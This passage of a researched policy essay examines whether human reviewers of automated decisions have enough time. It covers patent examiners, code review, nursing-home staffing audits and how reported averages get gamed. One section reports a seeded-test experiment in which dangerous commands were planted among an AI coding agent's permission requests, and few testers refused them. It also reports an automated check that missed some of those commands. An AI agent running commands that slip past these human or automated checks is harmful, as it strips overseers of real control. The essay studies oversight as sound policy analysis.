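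Senior examiners also grant more patents. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reported results from 1.4 million applications, in which those reviewed at grade GS-14 had a 29 per cent higher grant rate than those at GS-7. That comparison alone does not show that their shorter review times are responsible. The patent scholarship blog Written Description (2014) noted that earlier research by Lemley and Sampat had already found that experienced examiners grant more.

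In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) dealt with this problem by following the same examiners through a series of promotions, each of which reduced the time allowed per application. An examiner's consistent generosity cannot explain a change after promotion, and experience is unlikely to explain a sudden one because it builds up gradually. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more after their hours fell. The additional patents were also of below-average quality, which is a reason to doubt that the examiners had merely become quicker at recognising good inventions.

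The design has a weakness, since a promotion can change more than the hours. A newly promoted examiner may also have less supervision or less to prove. Still, the finding is much stronger evidence that time affects decisions than any comparison of fast and slow reviewers.

The effect may be large. According to IPWatchdog, the researchers estimated that doubling examination time would cut the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. Doubling would give top-grade examiners only about as many hours as the lowest grade already has. The estimate is less secure for junior examiners, because doubling their hours would go beyond anything in the data.

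Rushed patent examiners granted more applications because the law presumes that an application meets the requirements when the inventor files it. An examiner who cannot find a reason to reject it in the time available is expected to allow it. Rushed reviewers elsewhere would probably also choose whichever answer takes the least work. That answer was denial for Cigna's medical directors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to ProPublica.

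Patent examiners search earlier inventions and build their own case for or against a patent, so an extra hour lets them find more. The screeners in Elsheikh's cytology study, who missed more abnormal slides as they sped up, were also looking for abnormalities themselves. A reviewer who signs off a software's decision starts with its answer on the screen, and may use an extra hour differently or not at all.

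### Waiting for the software's advice and thinking first

Automation bias could make extra time less useful, because a reviewer who trusts the recommendation has little reason to keep checking. Researchers have tried to reduce that trust with cognitive forcing, which uses designs that make people think before they accept an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published the best-known experiment in 2021. As usually summarised, some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it to appear. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation immediately.

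The waiting design resembles a minimum review time, but participants waited before they saw the AI's suggestion, so they could spend the wait working on the problem themselves. Under most proposed minimums, the reviewer would have the recommendation on screen for the whole required time.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, reviews this research and reports that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce bias in an experiment where 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably the people a workplace rule most needs to reach.

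The review also describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. This result matters for setting a minimum review time. If a benefits officer can verify a recommendation by opening one payslip, two minutes may be enough. If verifying it means redoing the whole assessment, which takes an hour, a ten-minute minimum does not give the officer enough time to check it.

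There is less evidence on the effect of extra time alone. In a 2022 study, Rastogi and colleagues reportedly found that people who had more seconds for each decision were less likely to stay with an AI's wrong prediction. This suggests that time alone can help, at least over a short series of laboratory tasks, but it does not show that an office worker would use the extra seconds the same way on the two-hundredth file of the week.

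Asking reviewers to record a provisional decision before they see the software's answer therefore looks more promising than asking them to wait. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studied AI-assisted writing, notes that participants in earlier studies often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Reviewers would also need enough time to reach their own decision, so an employer that adopted this method might have to reduce caseloads anyway.

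### Code reviewers whose caseload doubled

Software companies are now seeing what happens when AI produces more work than people can review. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before the company merges it into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

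In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with enough months of data, monthly output per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

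| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after caseloads increased, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, and they approved most of the additional work silently. A cap on caseloads might have prevented the rise in silent approvals. It would not necessarily have produced more comments, since reviewers already approved half of all pull requests silently when caseloads were lower.

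A reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, so a silent approval is not always nominal sign-off. Some reviewers were evidently still reading AI-written changes, because reviewers left about 9 per cent more comments on them than on other changes of similar size by the same author, and the AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merger.

The drop in human review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. This lack of obvious harm is the most awkward finding for anyone who wants to cap caseloads, because much of the earlier human review may not have been preventing these failures. However, the AI reviewers may have caught the same errors. The reversal rate also misses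 many security flaws and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The company had few obstacles to using AI, so its experience may not be typical.

Open-source projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI involvement got a formal review from another person, and the rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

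Reviewers now use AI to keep up. In the developer survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent said they used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. This makes review time harder to interpret, because a developer might finish in two minutes whether an AI summary correctly pointed to the only risky line or left it out.

### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

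AI agents that act on a computer can ask permission before each step, which gives the user a very high caseload as a reviewer. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic has described the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By itself, that figure has the same weakness as the approval rate for search warrants, since most commands are safe. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users may pay more attention to plans because they see them less often and have opinions about them, but they can also reject an error-free plan as a matter of taste.

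Anthropic then ran the kind of test that the warrant researchers could not. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. This is a seeded test case, a case with a known error placed in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command.

The result separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss an error:

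**share of errors caught = share of cases really examined × share of errors recognised in those cases**

If nearly everyone who read the command would have recognised the danger, only about one tester in seven read it. More time would then help only if it led the others to read it. If the error were subtler, more time could also help testers who read every word, because they might need several minutes to work out what the command would do.

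Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that repetition wears down attention, and it supports limiting how many cases reviewers handle in a row as well as how fast they work. But the comparison may exaggerate the effect, because testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach 50.

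Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. Its new default replaces most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

The testers would also have added little to the automated check, which missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. They refused six of those 116, so using both checks would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who sees five such requests a week may do much better than one who sees fifty in an afternoon, though this experiment did not test that.

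### Ben Green's argument against human-oversight rules

If reviewers often miss errors, a law that relies on them may do more harm than one that does not. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). It usually appears in summaries as follows:

1. Many policies allow governments to use an algorithm in sensitive decisions as long as a person oversees it.
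2. Research suggests that people cannot reliably do this job. They accept wrong advice, and they also override good advice.
3. The promise of oversight nonetheless makes the algorithm seem safe, so governments adopt systems that they should have rejected.
4. When the system fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer, who had little control over it.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine the justification and the evidence.

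Caseload caps could worsen the problem he describes. An agency that can report five minutes of human review per case has a more impressive defence than one that can show only signatures, even if its reviewers catch no more errors than before.

One reply is that poor working conditions often cause poor oversight. The patent research supports this, since the same examiners became less thorough when their hours fell. If working conditions are the usual cause, more time and authority should improve oversight considerably. But all three forcing designs failed in the psychiatric experiment, which supports Green's more pessimistic view. Both views may be right about different jobs, since extra hours help someone who has to investigate more than someone who only has to agree.

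In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that a reviewer may be there not only to catch errors but also to explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the people affected with dignity. They want lawmakers to specify the reviewer's role. Someone who has lost a benefit may value a conversation with an official even if the official rarely changes the outcome. A minimum review time could protect that conversation, but the number of overrides would be a poor measure of its value.

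Human review can also slow a system down, which makes each decision more expensive. A minimum review time has this effect even if reviewers don't use the time to review, but a short minimum adds little cost. Cigna expected to save about $135 per denial by adding the nerve test to its automated list. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a two-minute minimum would reduce that saving by $5, and a 54-minute minimum would eliminate it.

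Much of the disagreement depends on what organisations would do if the law stopped giving them credit for a human reviewer. Green assumes that a public body could then be made to defend the algorithm itself, and would drop it if it could not. Without such a requirement, the body might keep the same algorithm and remove the reviewer, leaving people with bad decisions and less chance of having someone read their file.

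## How caseload figures are checked and how they are gamed

To enforce a caseload limit, a regulator has to know how many reviewers an organisation has, how long they work and how many cases they sign. The people who must obey the limit usually supply those figures, and outsiders seldom check them.

| Work | Figure | Who reports it | Who checks it | Penalty | Known evasion or distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
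| Insurers' doctors (Cigna) | Denials per doctor | Nobody; reporters obtained internal records | Courts, if patients sue | None for a high count alone | Signing batches without opening files, according to former staff |
| Debt-collection lawyers | Suits per lawyer, or seconds per file | Nobody, until a lawsuit forces disclosure | Judges and the CFPB | Damages or civil penalties | Matching two screens instead of reading the documents |
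| Pap-smear screeners | Slides and hours in 24 hours | The laboratory; screeners report work elsewhere | Federal and accreditation inspectors | Rescreening every slide from that day | Using the full-day limit for short shifts |
| Public defenders (Washington) | Case credits a year | The lawyer, by certificate | Courts, which check only that the certificate exists | Possible discipline for a false certificate | Understating private work |
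| Child-welfare caseworkers (Texas) | Children per caseworker | The state | Court-appointed monitors | Contempt of court | Extra shifts that the count omits |
| Content moderators (EU) | Moderators by language | The platform | The European Commission | Fines | None proven; reports omit most decisions to leave posts up |
| Nursing-home staff (US) | Nursing hours per resident per day | The home, from payroll | Federal auditors | The lowest staffing rating | Extra staff during inspections |

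Some of these differences depend on whether a law uses the number. No rule limits how many denials a Cigna doctor may sign, so Cigna had no reason to improve its count. Pressler and Pressler likewise had no reason to adjust the log that recorded Ralph Gulko's four-second review. Outsiders saw these records only through reporting or litigation, but the records are probably more trustworthy than most compliance reports because nobody prepared them for an inspector.

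Penalties depend partly on whether someone can redo the work. A laboratory keeps its slides, so an inspector can order a second reading, but nobody can redo the conversation a defence lawyer should have had with a client before a guilty plea. Washington instead relies on the threat of disciplining the lawyer who signs the certificate, although the county decides how many lawyers to hire. Texas had the most thorough outside checks because a federal court ordered them and the state had to pay.

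### Nursing homes' move to payroll records

The best evidence on checking such figures comes from US nursing homes, where the federal government stopped relying on the homes' own staffing estimates. Nurses there care for residents and do not sign off decisions, but the staffing measure works much like available time per case:

**hours per resident day = nursing hours worked in a day ÷ residents in the home that day**

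Until 2018 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) published staffing figures that each nursing home reported about once a year, covering the two weeks before an inspection. CMS doubted their accuracy and built the Payroll-Based Journal to replace them. Homes must now submit daily staffing hours every quarter, drawn from payroll and other records that an auditor can verify, according to *CMS Use of Data on Nursing Home Staffing* (2021), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

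Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski (2019) studied a year of these records, beginning in April 2017, from 15,399 homes. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported that 70 per cent of the homes had claimed more direct-care staff under the old system than their payroll records supported. The gap was widest at for-profit homes. KFF Health News also found a figure of 70 per cent, among more than 14,000 homes, and put the average decrease at 12 per cent.

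Medicare discouraged comparing the two systems because they cover different periods and count hours differently, so the average gap of 12 per cent does not measure dishonesty. For example, the payroll system deducts half an hour for meals from each eight-hour shift. If a home had previously counted those breaks, the deduction alone would lower its figure by about 6 per cent, half the average gap. The payroll system may also miss unpaid overtime by salaried staff, though Geng and her colleagues noted that four in five nursing-home employees are paid by the hour.

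Some of the remaining gap came from real nurses who were there only temporarily. Grabowski said in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) that staffing was abnormally high around inspections and returned to normal afterward. A home could therefore have reported its staffing for the two weeks truthfully and still misled anyone who took those weeks as typical.

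### How homes prepare for inspectors

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, measured this response by comparing each home's staffing near an inspection with its staffing on the same weekday in the same month. On the day of the largest response, nurses worked 10.2 more hours per home and nurse assistants worked 6.6 more, together about two extra eight-hour shifts.

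Homes also reduced the number of residents, which raises staff hours per resident just as adding staff does. Admissions fell by 9 per cent on their peak day, and temporary discharges, in which a resident leaves and returns within two weeks, rose by 4 per cent. Nearly all the additional discharged residents came back to the same home, mostly after a stay in hospital. Staff hours, admissions and discharges returned to about their usual levels as soon as the inspection ended.

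Nursing home inspections are supposed to be unannounced, but they often follow a predictable schedule. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) finds that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern, so the periods of reduced effort appear to harm patients. A regulator who always checks reviewers' caseloads in the last week of the quarter should expect a similar pattern among reviewers.

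The inspection ratings were still informative. Chen and Dillender estimated that a stay at a home with an above-median rating lowered a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 per cent. Even if most homes improve for the inspector, the better ones can still rank higher. But an inflated figure cannot establish that a fixed standard, such as a minimum review time, has been met.

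### What later audits found

In its 2021 report, HHS OIG called CMS's process for checking nurses' hours "robust". CMS excluded homes with improbable figures from its public data, and its contractors audited an average of 390 homes a quarter, or about a tenth of all homes each year. A home that failed an audit dropped to one star for staffing.

CMS also gave one star to homes that reported too many days without a registered nurse, the more highly trained of the two main grades of nurse. The number of homes reporting four or more such days in a quarter fell from 1,491 to 845 within a year. Some homes may have hired nurses and others may only have fixed their records.

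Five years later, HHS OIG reached a less favourable conclusion in *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026). Auditors sampled 100 items from registered nurses' reported hours for March 2024. Records did not support the reported hours in 45 items, and the nursing home provided no documents for two more. The auditors estimated that about 938,000 hours nationally, 5 per cent of the total, lacked support and that the errors affected 42 per cent of the nurses.

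According to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers, the errors arose because homes had reported hours that nobody worked, as well as meal breaks, training, off-site time and hours worked by nurses without a proper licence. Homes had also left out some hours that nurses did work, which made their staffing look lower than it was.

An error of 5 per cent matters little if a company claims that its reviewers read each file when they had only 12 seconds to do so. It matters more near a limit, because a reported average of six minutes could be 5.7. Limits on individual reviewers would need even better records, since errors affected such a large share of the nurses.

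The automatic checks also leave gaps. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Publishes Updates to PBJ Manual and FAQs* explains that a home may not report more than 22.5 hours of work for one person in a day, which rules out only absurd entries. PALTmed (2025), a medical association for long-term care, described an inspector general's finding that CMS flagged homes with no registered-nurse hours but not those with some hours but fewer than the required eight.

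### The federal minimum that never took effect

In May 2024 CMS adopted a national minimum of 3.48 nursing hours per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. It also required a registered nurse on site at all times. According to CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), two federal district courts struck down the main staffing requirements, and in July 2025 Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until 30 September 2034. CMS repealed them in December 2025, effective 2 February 2026, and restored the older requirement of a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day.

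CMS argued that a single number did not account for local labour supply or residents' needs, and that rural and tribal homes might have to close. Span reported in *These 3 policy moves are likely to change health care* that supporters cited an estimate that the rule would save 13,000 lives a year, while the industry said it required 100,000 caregivers who did not exist. Both sides argued mainly about cost, staffing and legal authority. CMS already had daily payroll data to check compliance, so better records would not have saved the rule.

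States can still set their own minimums, and 35 have some staffing standard. New York requires an average of 3.5 hours and has fined 45 homes more than $8 million, according to London Business News' *Trial Attorney David Oddo on the cost of nursing home neglect*, which features a lawyer who sues nursing homes. The first fines came only in 2026, for violations up to 2023. About half of the state's roughly 600 homes reportedly fall short, so most of these have not yet paid a fine.

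In November 2026, CMS proposed ending reports on how much Medicaid money goes to care workers' pay, according to Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Proposes Rule to Reduce Nursing Home and Health Care Burdens* (2026). A separate legal requirement covers the payroll records on staffing hours.

### How 2.9 minutes becomes 6.8

Suppose an insurer has 40 reviewers who each spend 147 hours a month on cases. Together they sign 120,000 denials that an AI system has recommended:

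**60 × 40 × 147 ÷ 120,000 = 2.9 minutes per denial**

A regulator then sets a minimum average of six minutes per denial. Reviewing the denials would take 12,000 hours, so the insurer needs 82 reviewers, 42 more than it has. It can instead change what it reports by counting 25 managers and trainees as reviewers, each with the same 147 hours, and relabelling 30 per cent of the denials as administrative, which takes them out of the count.

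| What the insurer reports | Reviewers | Denials | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 40 | 120,000 | 2.9 |
| Managers and trainees added | 65 | 120,000 | 4.8 |
| 30 per cent of denials relabelled | 40 | 84,000 | 4.2 |
| Both changes | 65 | 84,000 | 6.8 |

Neither change alone would raise the average to six minutes, but together they multiply it by 2.3. No denial gets any more attention than before. An insurer could defend each change separately, since managers do sometimes review files and some denials do concern a missing form.

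The regulator can uncover most such changes cheaply if it has the power to demand the insurer's logs and payroll. The costs below are rough estimates for an insurer of this size.

### Extra reviewers and extra hours

The regulator can find reviewers who do not review by counting the denials each person signed. Here, 40 people would have signed about 3,000 each and the other 25 none. An analyst could do this in a few hours. The insurer might respond by having each manager sign a few files, so the regulator should check how many files each person signed, not only whether they signed any.

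Some added staff are real but less qualified. Gandhi, Olenski and colleagues (2024), in *Alleviating Worker Shortages Through Targeted Subsidies*, studied a reform that tied Medicaid payments to nursing-home staffing and found that homes hired substantially more people, mostly in lower-wage roles. The hiring may well have helped residents, and an audit would find nothing false in the staffing figures. But if an insurer must have doctors review its denials, the rule has to count doctors separately. Checking 65 names against a public licence register would take about a day.

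Hours are harder to verify, because payroll records show that someone was at work but not what they were doing. If the 40 reviewers spend a quarter of their 147 hours in meetings and training, the true average review time is 2.2 minutes, not 2.9. The regulator can compare a sample of timesheets with payroll, calendars and the times of each reviewer's signatures.

Texas's health inspector general makes similar comparisons at individual nursing homes. Texas HHS OIG's *OIG inspectors discover errors in reported nursing home staff hours* describes a check of 964 payroll records at one home, which found that 85 per cent were accurate and that the home had no consistent system for recording nurses' hours. At another home, inspectors compared 22 timesheets with the federal data and found four overstated because the home had not deducted every meal break. Checking two days for each of the 40 reviewers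 would involve 80 timesheets and take about 20 hours at 15 minutes each.

Two employers can also report the same person for the same hours. This might not show up in the payroll system, because a nurse who works at several homes can have a different identification number at each. CMS told HHS OIG that it did not believe it had the authority to require a common number. A regulator could use medical licence numbers to identify doctors at little cost, but might need a new law to do so.

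### Cases that disappear from the count

If the regulator tracked the excluded share every month, it would see a sudden change when the insurer relabelled the 36,000 denials as administrative. It could then read a random sample of them. If even one in 20 needed a reviewer's judgment, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such denial. Reading the sample would take 15 hours at 15 minutes a file.

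The rule should also define a case before counting starts. The simplest definition is probably any decision that affects a person and carries a reviewer's name. An insurer could still exclude purely administrative denials, but only by removing the doctor's signature and sending them out as automatic.

### What an average leaves out

An accurate average can hide shortages at particular times. Williams, Zheng and White (2019) found in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* that nursing homes averaged 3.85 hours of staffing per resident day in 2017 and 2018, but that staffing was about 17 per cent lower at weekends than on weekdays. That is about 4.05 hours on weekdays and 3.36 at weekends. A home with those figures would have met a 3.48-hour minimum on its weekly average but fallen short every Saturday and Sunday. Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues (2022) also warned that average staffing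 may mask daily variation.

An insurer can also have its reviewers focus on the denials patients are most likely to challenge, much as the recruiting manager in the ICO's case study focused on applicants rated green.

The regulator can ask for the share of cases reviewed in less than the minimum time, broken down by day, reviewer and outcome. The insurer could produce this in a few hours if its software records when each file opens and closes. The data should cover the whole year, because an insurer that knows in advance which week will be checked can prepare for it, as nursing homes do for inspections.

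### Idle time on an open file

A minimum review time for each case prevents long reviews from offsetting rushed ones in an average, but software may record six minutes of review for a file that was open but unread.

Some people fake computer activity at work. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024) reports that Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment management unit in May 2024. According to disclosures to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, the bank dismissed them after reviewing allegations of "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". Fortune (2024) also reported the dismissals. Devices that imitate mouse movement cost less than $20, according to Financial Planning's *Wells fires wealth managers on hybrid schedules over faking work*. The same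 devices would defeat software that measures review by keyboard activity, although nothing suggests that the dismissed employees were reviewing cases.

Comparing total recorded review time with payroll hours can reveal some idle time, and an analyst could do it in an afternoon. If the insurer's 40 reviewers record six minutes for each of 120,000 denials, their files have been open for 12,000 hours. Payroll shows only 5,880 hours of work, so each reviewer must have had about two files open at once, on average.

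The comparison fails if the insurer hires 82 people who sit at their desks without reading the files. Closer surveillance would not help much either, because a reviewer can read a long letter without touching the mouse or scroll through it without reading. The regulator has to find out whether the reviewer noticed what was in the file.

### Planting known errors in the queue

Airports test whether baggage screeners are paying attention. Screeners watch X-ray images for hours and almost never see a bomb, so their attention can lapse without anyone knowing. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and records a miss if the screener doesn't spot it. Many countries require the technique, and airports also use it to identify screeners who perform poorly (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image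 Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

As usually summarised, a laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers searching simulated bags missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the bags contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one bag in 100 did. Adding test images makes threats less rare for the screener, so the tests may improve detection as well as measure it.

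Projected images do not guarantee good screening. American airports had used them for years when, in 2015, undercover US investigators reportedly got mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the result is not a detection rate for X-ray screeners.

The insurer's seeded test cases would be claims that the software recommends denying although the medical record plainly supports payment. If each reviewer were given ten, a reviewer who usually catches 80 per cent of such cases would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of catching at least four. A reviewer who usually catches 10 per cent would have about a 1 in 80 chance. Ten cases are enough, then, to tell a careful reviewer from one who is barely reading, but telling a reviewer who catches 80 per cent from one who catches 70 per cent would take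 nearly 300 cases each.

Giving each of the 40 reviewers ten test cases a month would add 400 cases to a queue of 120,000, or one for every 300 already there. Reviewing them would take 40 hours at six minutes each. Writing 400 different cases would take longer, at 400 hours a month if a doctor needed an hour for each. Giving every reviewer the same ten would reduce the writing to ten hours, but reviewers could warn each other.

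Seeded test cases have several other weaknesses:

- Reviewers may recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample of projected images, and the screeners found visual flaws in about a quarter of them.
- An insurer that writes its own test cases can make the errors obvious. An outside auditor should write them and decide when they appear.
- A reviewer who overturns every recommendation would catch every planted error, so the auditor must also count how often the reviewer rejects correct recommendations.
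- A test case must not affect a real person. The software has to intercept it before any letter goes out.
- Some work does not allow them. An agency can plant a false statement in a file, but it cannot ask a caseworker to visit a child who does not exist.

Planting dangerous requests among real ones still tests whether reviewers refuse them, which counts of cases or minutes cannot show. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its testers' permission requests, fewer than one tester in seven refused them.

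### Whether companies would remove the reviewers

A company facing strict checks might automate its reviews entirely to eliminate the cost of human reviewers. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, the insurer in the example spends $882,000 a month on its 40 reviewers. Meeting the six-minute minimum honestly would roughly double that, to $1.8 million.

Whether the insurer has that choice depends on the law. California, Arizona and Maryland do not let software alone deny care on medical grounds, whereas UK employers may reject applicants automatically if they provide safeguards. A caseload limit is therefore more likely to produce additional review where the law requires a person to decide.

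There is little direct evidence of companies automating to escape a caseload limit. The closest precedent is in Pap screening, where laboratories adopted imaging systems that let each screener handle more slides under the federal cap, but the laboratories kept their screeners and had other reasons to buy the systems. TikTok removes most prohibited videos without human review, but no law caps its moderators' caseloads.

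Losing nominal sign-off might do people little harm and could even help them. Applicants who know that software made the decision can use the legal safeguards for automated decisions, but a manager's signature may lead applicants to believe that somebody read their application.

Hurried reviewers may still catch some errors. If 2 per cent of the insurer's 120,000 monthly denials are wrong, that is 2,400 errors a month. Reviewers who catch one in ten of them spare 240 people a wrongful denial. Full automation would remove even this poor protection.

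The insurer could keep its 40 reviewers and have them handle only appeals. If 5 per cent of patients appealed, as Cigna once estimated for its own denials, there would be 6,000 appeals a month, and reviewers would have almost an hour for each, so they could review them far better. But if wrongly denied patients were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, only 120 of the 2,400 would appeal, half as many as the hurried reviewers would have helped.

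A regulator could reduce that problem by also requiring human review of a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. Reviewing 600 files a month at half an hour each would take 300 hours, about 5 per cent of the reviewers' time. The regulator could use the results to estimate how often the software is wrong. If the error rate was 2 per cent, the sample would include about 12 wrongful denials.
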